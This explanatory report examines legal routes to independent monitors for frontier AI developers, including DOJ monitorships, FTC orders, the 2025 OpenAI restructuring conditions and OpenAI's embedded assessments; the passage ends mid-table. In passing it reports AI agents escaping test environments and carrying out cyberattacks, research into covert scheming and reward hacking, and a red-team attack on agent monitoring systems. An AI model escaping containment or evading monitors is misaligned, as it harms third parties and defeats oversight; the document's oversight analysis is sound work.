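# Legal routes to an independent monitor for AI developers

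## What an independent monitor is and how the law creates one

An independent monitor is an outsider who checks whether a company is meeting its obligations, and whom the company must admit under a court order, a settlement or an agency order. American prosecutors and regulators have long used monitors in cases of fraud, bribery and similar corporate misconduct. The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly do not have monitors. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, but much of what the company promises in it is voluntary, and the company usually judges for itself whether it has kept its promises. A monitor would make that judgment instead. But a company comes under a monitor only after some legal event, not merely by making a promise.

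The US Department of Justice has described the role in the most detail. Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, told federal prosecutors that a monitor is independent and works for neither the company nor the government. The company may not use the monitor as its lawyer. The monitor's main job is to check whether the company is carrying out reforms meant to stop the misconduct from happening again. The monitor does not punish the company or investigate the original offense, but may need to understand what went wrong. Morford's guidance covers only criminal cases that end in a deal, such as a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them while the company meets conditions. Civil settlements create similar roles, often under other names.

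### Other kinds of overseer

Where an overseer's authority comes from and what the overseer does with it are more useful to know than the overseer's title. Morford noted that some agreements call the monitor a consultant or an expert.

| Overseer | Source of authority | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | Court order, settlement or agency order | Checks whether the company meets its obligations |
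| Third-party auditor | Statute, settlement or contract | Tests compliance with stated requirements at set intervals and reports the findings |
| Independent assessor | Some Federal Trade Commission orders | Reviews the company from outside; the title is the Commission's own |
| Compliance consultant | Securities settlement | Recommends changes that the company must generally adopt |
| Technical committee | Antitrust judgment | Checks a technology company's compliance, as a small group of experts |
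| Monitoring trustee | European competition or merger decision | Watches compliance with the decision |
| Government inspector | Statute | Examines regulated businesses as a public official |
| Board committee | The company's own governance rules | Supervises management from inside the company |

An auditor works from a list of requirements on a set schedule, while a monitor usually stays longer and has more freedom to investigate the problems it finds. The outside reviewer in Meta's 2026 consent judgment is an auditor in this sense.

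Government inspectors can visit a company even if it has no record of misconduct. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite nuclear power, banking and meat production as industries where American law already provides for onsite examination. Inspectors report to an agency that can usually act on the findings itself, but a monitor has no such powers and depends on whoever can enforce the order.

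The members of a board committee are directors, so they answer for the organization they oversee. The committee can still look like outside oversight, particularly when its members hold no management job. The main example among AI developers is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the company described in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) as an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. Its members may well be independent of the executives, but they are still OpenAI directors.

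### The chain from duty to monitor

Most monitors are appointed through the same sequence. A company has a binding duty, or it has made a public statement on which others may rely. Someone alleges that the company broke the duty or that the statement was misleading, and an authority with power over the matter opens a case. The case ends in a settlement, judgment or order, one term of which requires the company to accept a monitor. If the two sides settle, an agency or court often issues the terms as a binding consent order or consent judgment, usually without an admission of wrongdoing.

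Suppose an AI developer tells customers that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, and a former employee reveals that two models went out untested. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues the developer for a deceptive practice, meaning a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The developer settles, and one of its undertakings, or specific promises in the settlement, is to hire an outside reviewer whom the attorney general approves. Once a judge has signed the settlement, the reviewer's access no longer depends on the developer's goodwill, because the attorney general can go back to the judge if the developer withholds test records that the settlement covers.

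The sequence can stop at any point, and it often stops just before a monitor is appointed. An authority with a strong case can accept a fine and a promise of reform without requiring a monitor. According to Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One*, the Justice Department's Fraud Section imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. Current federal policy makes monitorships harder to impose. In *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Galeotti (2025) told prosecutors to consider whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects US interests, whether another regulator can do the job, and whether the company's own controls already work. Prosecutors must also show that the benefit of a monitor outweighs the cost.

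A statute can require an independent monitor even if no one has accused the developer of a breach. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, which it defines by computing power and revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year.

### Seven questions

Forms of oversight differ in what triggers them, who appoints the overseer, who pays, what the overseer may see and can compel, who reads the reports and how long the arrangement lasts. In federal criminal cases, the trigger for a monitor is a criminal settlement together with a prosecutor's finding that one is needed. The Justice Department's guidance also covers the other points, some only loosely.

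How the monitor is appointed causes the most argument. Morford allowed the company to pick a candidate, subject to the government's veto, or the government to list at least three candidates for the company to choose from. Under Galeotti's policy, the company proposes three to five candidates and names its favorite, and prosecutors then interview them all. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) gives the department's Antitrust Division its own procedure for selecting a monitor or recommending one to a court or probation office.

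Neil Getnick, a practicing monitor, objects to letting the company nominate candidates. In the *Interview with Neil Getnick* (2024), he granted that the process can technically produce an independent monitor but called it a race to the bottom, because the company will want to reward the candidate least likely to do the job well. He would have the government nominate candidates instead. His worry is reasonable, since a firm that wants more monitoring work has a reason to please the companies that choose the nominees. Galeotti's policy offers some protection because prosecutors can reject all the nominees and the company must certify that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years afterward.

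The company pays for the monitor, but the government helps control the budget. Galeotti requires a cap on hourly rates, an overall budget, and the Criminal Division's approval of a cost estimate before each phase of work. These rules protect the company from excessive bills, but they also let prosecutors, rather than the company, decide how much monitoring it pays for.

Morford said a monitor's responsibilities should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of the same misconduct recurring, which also limits the monitor's access. For example, a monitor appointed at an AI developer over false claims about one kind of safety test would have good reason to see the records of that test, but might have no claim to see how the company trains its models.

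A monitor can only recommend changes, and the company decides whether to adopt them. If the company refuses, the refusal and its reasons go to the government, which may consider them when deciding whether the company has kept the agreement. The company is under pressure to comply because prosecutors could still bring charges. In 2010 the Department of Justice added that an agreement should explain what role the department could play in resolving disputes between the monitor and the company.

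Morford provided for periodic written reports to the government and the company, but not for publishing them. The monitor should report some discoveries only to the government, including new misconduct that endangers public health or safety or that involves senior management. The length of a monitorship depends on how serious the problem is and how much work is needed to fix it. In most cases the government should be able to extend it if the company has not met its obligations, and to end it early if circumstances change enough to make a monitor unnecessary.

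### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit outsiders without any of these legal mechanisms. Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Support for the idea grew after OpenAI models escaped a test environment earlier in the year and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access."

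OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate assignment:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months, as it explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are to look for such behavior in training, in testing and in OpenAI's internal use of its models.
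- METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehavior that the company's own tests may have missed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, has preliminary agreement.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
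- Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve beforehand, may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may also read the models' raw reasoning, transcripts from earlier training runs and selected test materials. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce says these terms do not give it employee-like access. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace.

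Others made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

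A monitor in Apollo's position could take that disagreement to the government. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce may also approach the committee directly. Every stage is inside OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

The terms on publication are more generous. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The committee receives the complete version. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its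 conclusions. These terms improve on earlier practice, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post (METR 2026).

OpenAI can end the arrangement by not renewing it. The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks and the Apollo pilot four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. In its account, Transluce mentions no right for either side to leave early and no penalty for doing so, so an early exit would be a matter of contract between the two. OpenAI has linked the program to commitments it made under what Mowshowitz calls the White House Accord, but he also observed that nobody was forcing the company to act.

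Voluntary access can still produce findings. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, as Charnock and colleagues recount, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Inviting assessors in could also help a developer argue later that it doesn't need a monitor, because under Galeotti's policy prosecutors consider whether a company's voluntary hiring of outside experts makes one unnecessary.

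### How a voluntary commitment acquires legal force

Altman's pledge was public and fairly specific, and by Transluce's own account the November terms fall short of it. Before a court or agency could appoint a monitor because of that gap, the voluntary commitment would need legal force, which it can acquire in three ways.

A developer's pledge may count as a statement to consumers or investors. If it misleads them about something important, a consumer protection or securities authority may have a case. Much depends on the wording, which developers choose carefully. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for external evaluation "as appropriate," and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible." A company that skipped outside testing under such a policy could argue that testing was not feasible. A promise of "employee-like access" leaves less room for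 that defense. The authority would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers or investors, and it is generally harder to challenge a change of plan than a false claim about current practice.

A commitment can also be written into an agreement with someone who can enforce it. During OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, state attorneys general required the directors of its for-profit company to consider only the charitable mission when deciding safety and security issues, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain. If the company violates such a term, an attorney general can allege that it broke the agreement, without having to prove that anyone was misled.

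Finally, a statute can require a company to write a safety framework and follow it, as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act does. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to address that act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It keeps this document separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it said includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models. It applies to models in internal use only in some cases, and only to risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A safety practice that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is probably still voluntary under those laws.

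## Federal Trade Commission orders over deceptive safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal law against misleading consumers, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC can apply Section 5 to AI companies without any new law, which makes it an obvious agency to act when a developer misdescribes its safety work. In some settlements, it has required a company to accept an independent assessor for as long as 20 years. State attorneys general bring similar suits under state law, and securities regulators handle misleading statements to investors.

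### The elements of deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement that courts have since cited with approval. The test has three elements:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as hospital administrators, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would take the message.
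3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or how they use the product.

The Commission does not have to find a customer who believed the claim. It also does not have to prove actual injury, as Fair (2019), an FTC lawyer, noted in an outline of the law. It judges the overall impression, so an accurate passage deep in a document may not make up for a misleading headline. An omission counts as deceptive if it turns what the company did say into a half-truth. For example, a developer that advertises an outside safety test might mislead customers if it doesn't mention that the tester saw only an earlier version of the model.

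Companies have more freedom with opinions and boasts. The Commission generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers would not take seriously, and honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. One seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase literally, but the Commission disagreed because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. A developer that calls its model "responsibly built" is probably safe if it says nothing more. But "We test every model for hacking ability before release" is a factual claim that could be checked against the company's own records.

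### Applying the test to the White House accord

The accord to which OpenAI linked its embedded assessments is a useful commitment to test. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company would also set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding."

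Suppose a year later one of the companies has no external auditor. "Robust" is a matter of judgment, so the Commission would struggle to prove that part of the promise false. The promise of an auditor is much more concrete, but it concerns the future. The Commission's 1983 examples of deception include failing to perform promised services, but those are usually services a customer has bought. Here the Commission would probably need evidence that the company never meant to hire an auditor, or that it gave customers the impression it already had one.

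The case would be stronger if the company then told customers that it follows the accord. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) addresses similar claims about privacy. It prohibits Facebook from misrepresenting whether it adheres to any privacy or security program sponsored by a government or a standards body, including the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield, which companies joined voluntarily. By the same reasoning, a developer that claimed to follow the accord while it had no auditor would be making a false statement about the present.

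It is less clear that the accord reached consumers in the relevant sense. Trump posted it on his social media site, and the press covered it widely, but the companies signed it at a political event rather than while selling anything. A developer that repeated the promise on a product page, or in a presentation to banks, would be easier to pursue. A bank's security staff would probably also expect more of an "independent external auditor" than a casual chatbot user would.

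The Commission presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, meaning that they matter to consumers. A developer could contest both presumptions. The presumption about express claims rests partly on the idea that a business would not advertise a feature unless it thought customers cared, which is less convincing for a document signed at the White House. The developer could contest the presumption about safety claims because many of the risks covered by developers' safety frameworks fall on people other than their customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may keep using it even if the developer's models could break into another company's network. The Commission could respond with consumer surveys or testimony, or show that customers pay more for a product with the advertised feature. Business customers' security questionnaires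 might be the best evidence, because they record what a buyer asked about before signing a contract.

The accord alone looks like a weak basis for a deception case. To prove the claim false, the Commission would want the auditor's contract, if there was one, and the board committee's minutes. Internal messages might show what executives intended when they signed.

### What the Commission can impose

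The Commission can issue an order through its own administrative process, usually by settlement, or ask a federal court for an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it. A first deceptive practice usually leads to an order rather than a fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the Commission's main power to seek injunctions does not allow it to obtain refunds for consumers. The Commission can still recover money in other ways, particularly when a company has broken one of the Commission's specific rules.

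Breaking an FTC order is far more expensive than settling the original complaint. The law allows civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can commit many violations. Facebook's first settlement, which became final in 2012, involved no fine. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken that order by misleading users about their control over their data and about what outsiders could see, and by failing to maintain an adequate privacy program. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

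The Commission can require an assessor even if a company has not broken an earlier order. In 2020 the Commission alleged that Zoom had misled users about how strongly it encrypted their calls. It was Zoom's first case of this kind, and the settlement required a security program and an outside assessment every two years. The case is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer's first offense, because Zoom's claims concerned technical protections that customers could not check themselves.

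For getting an independent monitor, the kind of order matters more than the number of offenses. When a company exaggerates what a product can do, the Commission typically tells it to stop and to have evidence for future claims. When a company fails to protect people's data, the Commission often requires a continuing program of safeguards, which an assessor then checks. An assessor at an AI developer would similarly need a defined safety program to check, and the Commission would have to describe that program precisely. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the Commission's data security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without telling the company what to do. An order that demanded only "reasonable AI safety" would invite the same objection.

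### The assessors at Facebook and Rite Aid

Facebook settled in July 2019, but the Commission could not change its 2012 order until a judge approved the settlement (FTC, 2020). The judge approved it on April 23, 2020, and the Commission issued the modified order four days later. Facebook already had an assessor under the 2012 order, and the new terms strengthened the assessor's position.

| Question | Facebook order as modified in 2020 |
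|---|---|
| What triggered it | A settlement of claims that Facebook broke its 2012 order and Section 5 |
| Who selects the assessor | Facebook, with the approval of a board committee of independent directors and an FTC official |
| Who pays | No clause on payment, but Facebook must obtain the assessments, so it presumably pays |
| What the assessor may see | All relevant material, unless Facebook has a reasonable claim of legal privilege |
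| What the assessor can compel | Disclosure of relevant facts, but no changes to the company |
| Who reads the reports | The Commission and the board committee, with no requirement to publish |
| How long it lasts | 20 years, or longer if the government sues again over a breach |

The first assessment covered 180 days, and later ones cover two years each. The assessor must identify weaknesses, list the evidence behind each finding and explain why that evidence is sufficient. No finding may rely mainly on management's statements. Facebook must send each assessment to the Commission within 10 days of its completion. The assessor must give the Commission the underlying documents on request and cannot refuse by claiming trade secrecy or privilege. AI developers often cite trade secrets when they limit outsiders' access, so this term would be useful in an order against one of them.

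Between assessments, the assessor meets the board committee every quarter, partly without management. Facebook can remove the assessor only if a majority of the committee agrees, and the FTC official must approve any replacement. If Facebook confirms that an outside company has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report the misuse to the assessor and the Commission within 30 days.

Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. If the risk is material, Facebook must record which safeguards it rejected and why, and the assessor receives these reports every quarter. An order against an AI developer could apply the same procedure to new models, including those used only inside the company. The assessor would then see which tests and protections the developer had rejected, but the developer could still release the model.

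Senior executives also risk personal penalties. Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that Facebook's privacy program complies with the order, and the FTC (2019) warned that a false certification could bring individual civil and criminal penalties. This gives the chief executive a reason to take an assessor's criticism seriously, even though the assessor cannot order changes.

None of this guarantees compliance. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented from the Facebook settlement, and Chopra argued that it left the company's business incentives in place. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken both the 2012 and the 2020 orders. Facebook had told users that apps would lose access to their nonpublic information after 90 days without use, but in some cases it kept sharing that information. This began in April 2018, when the company was already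 under an order and had an assessor. But the 2023 action also relied on gaps that the newer assessor had found in the privacy program, so the assessor's reports did give the government grounds to act.

Rite Aid's case involved AI more directly. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and the Commission alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the Commission sued on December 19, 2023, over the facial recognition and a breach of a 2010 order on information security. A court approved the settlement on February 26, 2024, and the Commission modified the 2010 order on March 5. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security in its stores for five years.

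The order also requires Rite Aid to obtain an initial assessment and another every two years from an assessor, whom Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition* describes as a qualified, objective and independent outside professional. Rite Aid must give the assessor the relevant information and material. Orders of this type commonly last 20 years and let FTC staff approve the assessor. But the FTC made clear when it announced the settlement that the assessments cover Rite Aid's information security program, not the accuracy of its facial recognition, so the order provides no outside assessor for the faulty AI system that led to the case.

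The Commission does not always need a false statement to act. In Rite Aid, it also called the company's use of facial recognition unfair rather than deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A developer that made no safety promises could still face an unfairness claim, although the Commission would have to prove likely harm.

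### Orders over what AI products can do

Most of the Commission's AI cases have been about ordinary sales claims. Workado, for example, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised 98% accuracy, but testing on general text found 53%, only slightly better than guessing. The final order, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future claims about effectiveness. The company must also notify eligible customers and send the Commission compliance reports, but the order does not provide for an outside assessor.

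Air AI sold software that it said could replace human sales and customer service staff. The Commission accused it of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds. The company's 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, most of which the Commission suspended. The Commission could obtain a money judgment despite the 2021 Supreme Court ruling because it also accused Air AI of breaking specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. The settlement's main purpose was to stop the sales practices, and it does not appear to include an assessor either.

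The Commission could easily repeat its Workado case against a larger developer. If a company advertised that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, the Commission could have an expert run a representative set of requests and count the refusals. It could not test a claim that the company "takes safety seriously" this way. But the remedy for a false refusal rate would probably be an order like Workado's, under which the company reports on itself.

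### The reversal of the Rytr order

The Commission can also withdraw an order. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. In 2024 the Commission alleged that the feature added specific details users had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from selling any service for writing reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025.

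In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the Commission to review investigations begun under the previous administration, and to review existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the Commission set aside the Rytr order, finding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. On the first point, it reasoned that a tool is not unlawful merely because some customers might misuse it. The complaint had not shown that fake reviews from Rytr had deceived shoppers, and a business might use the feature to draft an honest review.

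There is a reasonable case for the original order. A review with invented details about a product is hard to use honestly, and a subscriber who generates thousands of them is unlikely to have bought that many products. Rytr had also agreed to the terms. If the Commission cancels settled orders when its leadership changes, other companies have less reason to expect a 20-year commitment to last.

The legal reasoning in Rytr would not prevent a case over a developer's safety claims, because the developer would have made the deceptive statement itself, rather than supplied a product that a customer might use to write one. The concern about innovation is a bigger obstacle. A developer could argue that a safety program and an assessor would slow its research, and the Action Plan gives the Commission a reason to take that argument seriously. An assessor's appointment might also end when the administration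 changes.

### The 2026 policy statement

On July 1, 2026, the Commission proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order that directed the Commission to address state laws requiring changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) argued that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts a system's outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. It also suggested that federal law overrides conflicting state laws and gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek public comment.

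Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the Commission's earlier AI work, which mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do. The new theory relies partly on what companies imply about their products. If selling a chatbot implies that its answers are objective, then by similar reasoning it could also imply that the developer has tested the chatbot for serious dangers. The Commission has not drawn that conclusion.

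In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) objected that the proposal wrongly treats AI outputs as inherently neutral and reliable, and that it misunderstands how state and federal consumer protection laws fit together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the Commission a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF also warned that vague standards would let officials put improper pressure on developers. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* called the deception theory fairly aggressive but found little real argument for overriding state laws.

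These objections matter for safety cases too. The Commission would be in a stronger legal position if it kept to facts such as whether a company ran a test before release. A dispute over such facts would not involve the government in judging speech, or at least not to the same extent as a dispute over whether a model's answers are neutral.

### Investigations of frontier developers

The Commission has been looking at OpenAI's public claims since 2023, when it demanded the company's statements about its products' capabilities, accuracy and risks, along with any research on how consumers understood those products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. Such research would help show how reasonable consumers read a safety claim. In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a complaint asking the Commission to investigate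 OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices. Anyone can file such a complaint, but the Commission does not have to act on it, and it has not announced a case in response to EPIC's.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they tell users and parents about possible harms. The orders were for a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

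The current investigation is more serious. The Commission opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. On October 14 the Commission sent each company a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The Commission could use those records to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

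OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC," according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 26 the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Ferguson also co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered AI companies to report and fix security incidents immediately. His dual role could make it easier for a developer to argue that a case against it is political.

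By late October the Commission had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. If it brings a case about marketing alone, the result could be like Workado's, an order to stop making the claim and keep evidence for future claims. An assessor is more likely if the Commission alleges that a company's safeguards were inadequate, because the remedy could then include a safety program that someone has to check.

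## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure after it accepted 20 conditions, several of them about safety. They had authority because a charity controlled the company, so they did not need a deception case like the FTC's.

### Why two states had authority

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control to pay for its research.

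The people a charity serves usually cannot sue its directors, so a state attorney general represents them. Kathy Jennings has this role in Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charities under a state law that also covers out-of-state nonprofits with business or assets in California, such as OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

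In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a for-profit company that would run the business alone, while the nonprofit worked on causes such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business, because they supervise charities and no charity would have controlled it. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, and Bonta was investigating too. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

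Under the final plan, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Class N shares that let it appoint the company's directors.

The attorneys general agreed not to object to the plan in return for promises from OpenAI, but they did not formally approve it. This arrangement let them ask for things that no statute requires. For example, OpenAI had to agree to report to the public on its mission, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations.

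### Safety decisions and the committee

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*, dated October 27, 2025, contains most of the detail on these conditions. Under Clause 8, the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, must require directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

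Suppose a competitor is about to release a better model, and OpenAI's next model has an unsolved safety problem. Under clause 8, the directors cannot give any weight to the sales they would lose by waiting. They could still argue that staying ahead of a less careful rival better serves the mission, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that argument from a commercial one.

The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum counts everything the Safety and Security Committee does but does not otherwise define the phrase. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

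Under clauses 9 to 11, the committee must remain a committee of the Foundation's board, and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general that contract and any material amendments. It has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

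The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making a material change to this authority.

The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get, along with any other safety information they receive. If managers keep a problem from the directors, though, the chair may not hear of it either. Clause 13 provides another way to find out, since the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

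### Reports, meetings and outside experts

The company must publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission (clause 17). Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year (clause 18). OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations. Clause 18 does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so the directors who know most about safety decisions need not attend the meetings.

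Clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The clause gives the attorney general time to review the change and, if necessary, go to court, but no power to veto it. An incomplete notice does not start the 21-day period.

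Clause 20 comes closest to outside monitoring. It allows the California Attorney General to hire experts or consultants without OpenAI's agreement and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. The experts may help only with transactions that require the 21 days' notice. They could study a merger, for example, but the clause gives no basis for hiring an engineer to check whether OpenAI tested a model properly before release.

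### Delaware's statement

Delaware set out its terms in a Statement of No Objection on October 28. They largely match California's: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the committee's power to halt releases, and at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents, Delaware also requires the annual reports, the regular meetings and the 21 days' notice, and allows for experts. The promises to keep the headquarters in California appear only in California's version.

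California's memorandum is an agreement that both sides signed, with its own clause on disputes, while Delaware's document is a statement by Attorney General Jennings, who made OpenAI's commitments a condition of issuing it. To enforce them, Jennings may therefore depend more on her general authority over Delaware nonprofits than on contract law, but she has the advantage that OpenAI's directors owe their duties under Delaware law.

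### Whether the conditions amount to a monitor

The conditions split a monitor's work between the Safety and Security Committee, which has power inside OpenAI, and the attorneys general, who are outside it. California's terms are the clearest on both roles.

| Question | Safety and Security Committee | Attorney general and any experts |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | OpenAI created the committee in 2024; the conditions preserve it | The 2025 restructuring; for experts, notice of a covered change |
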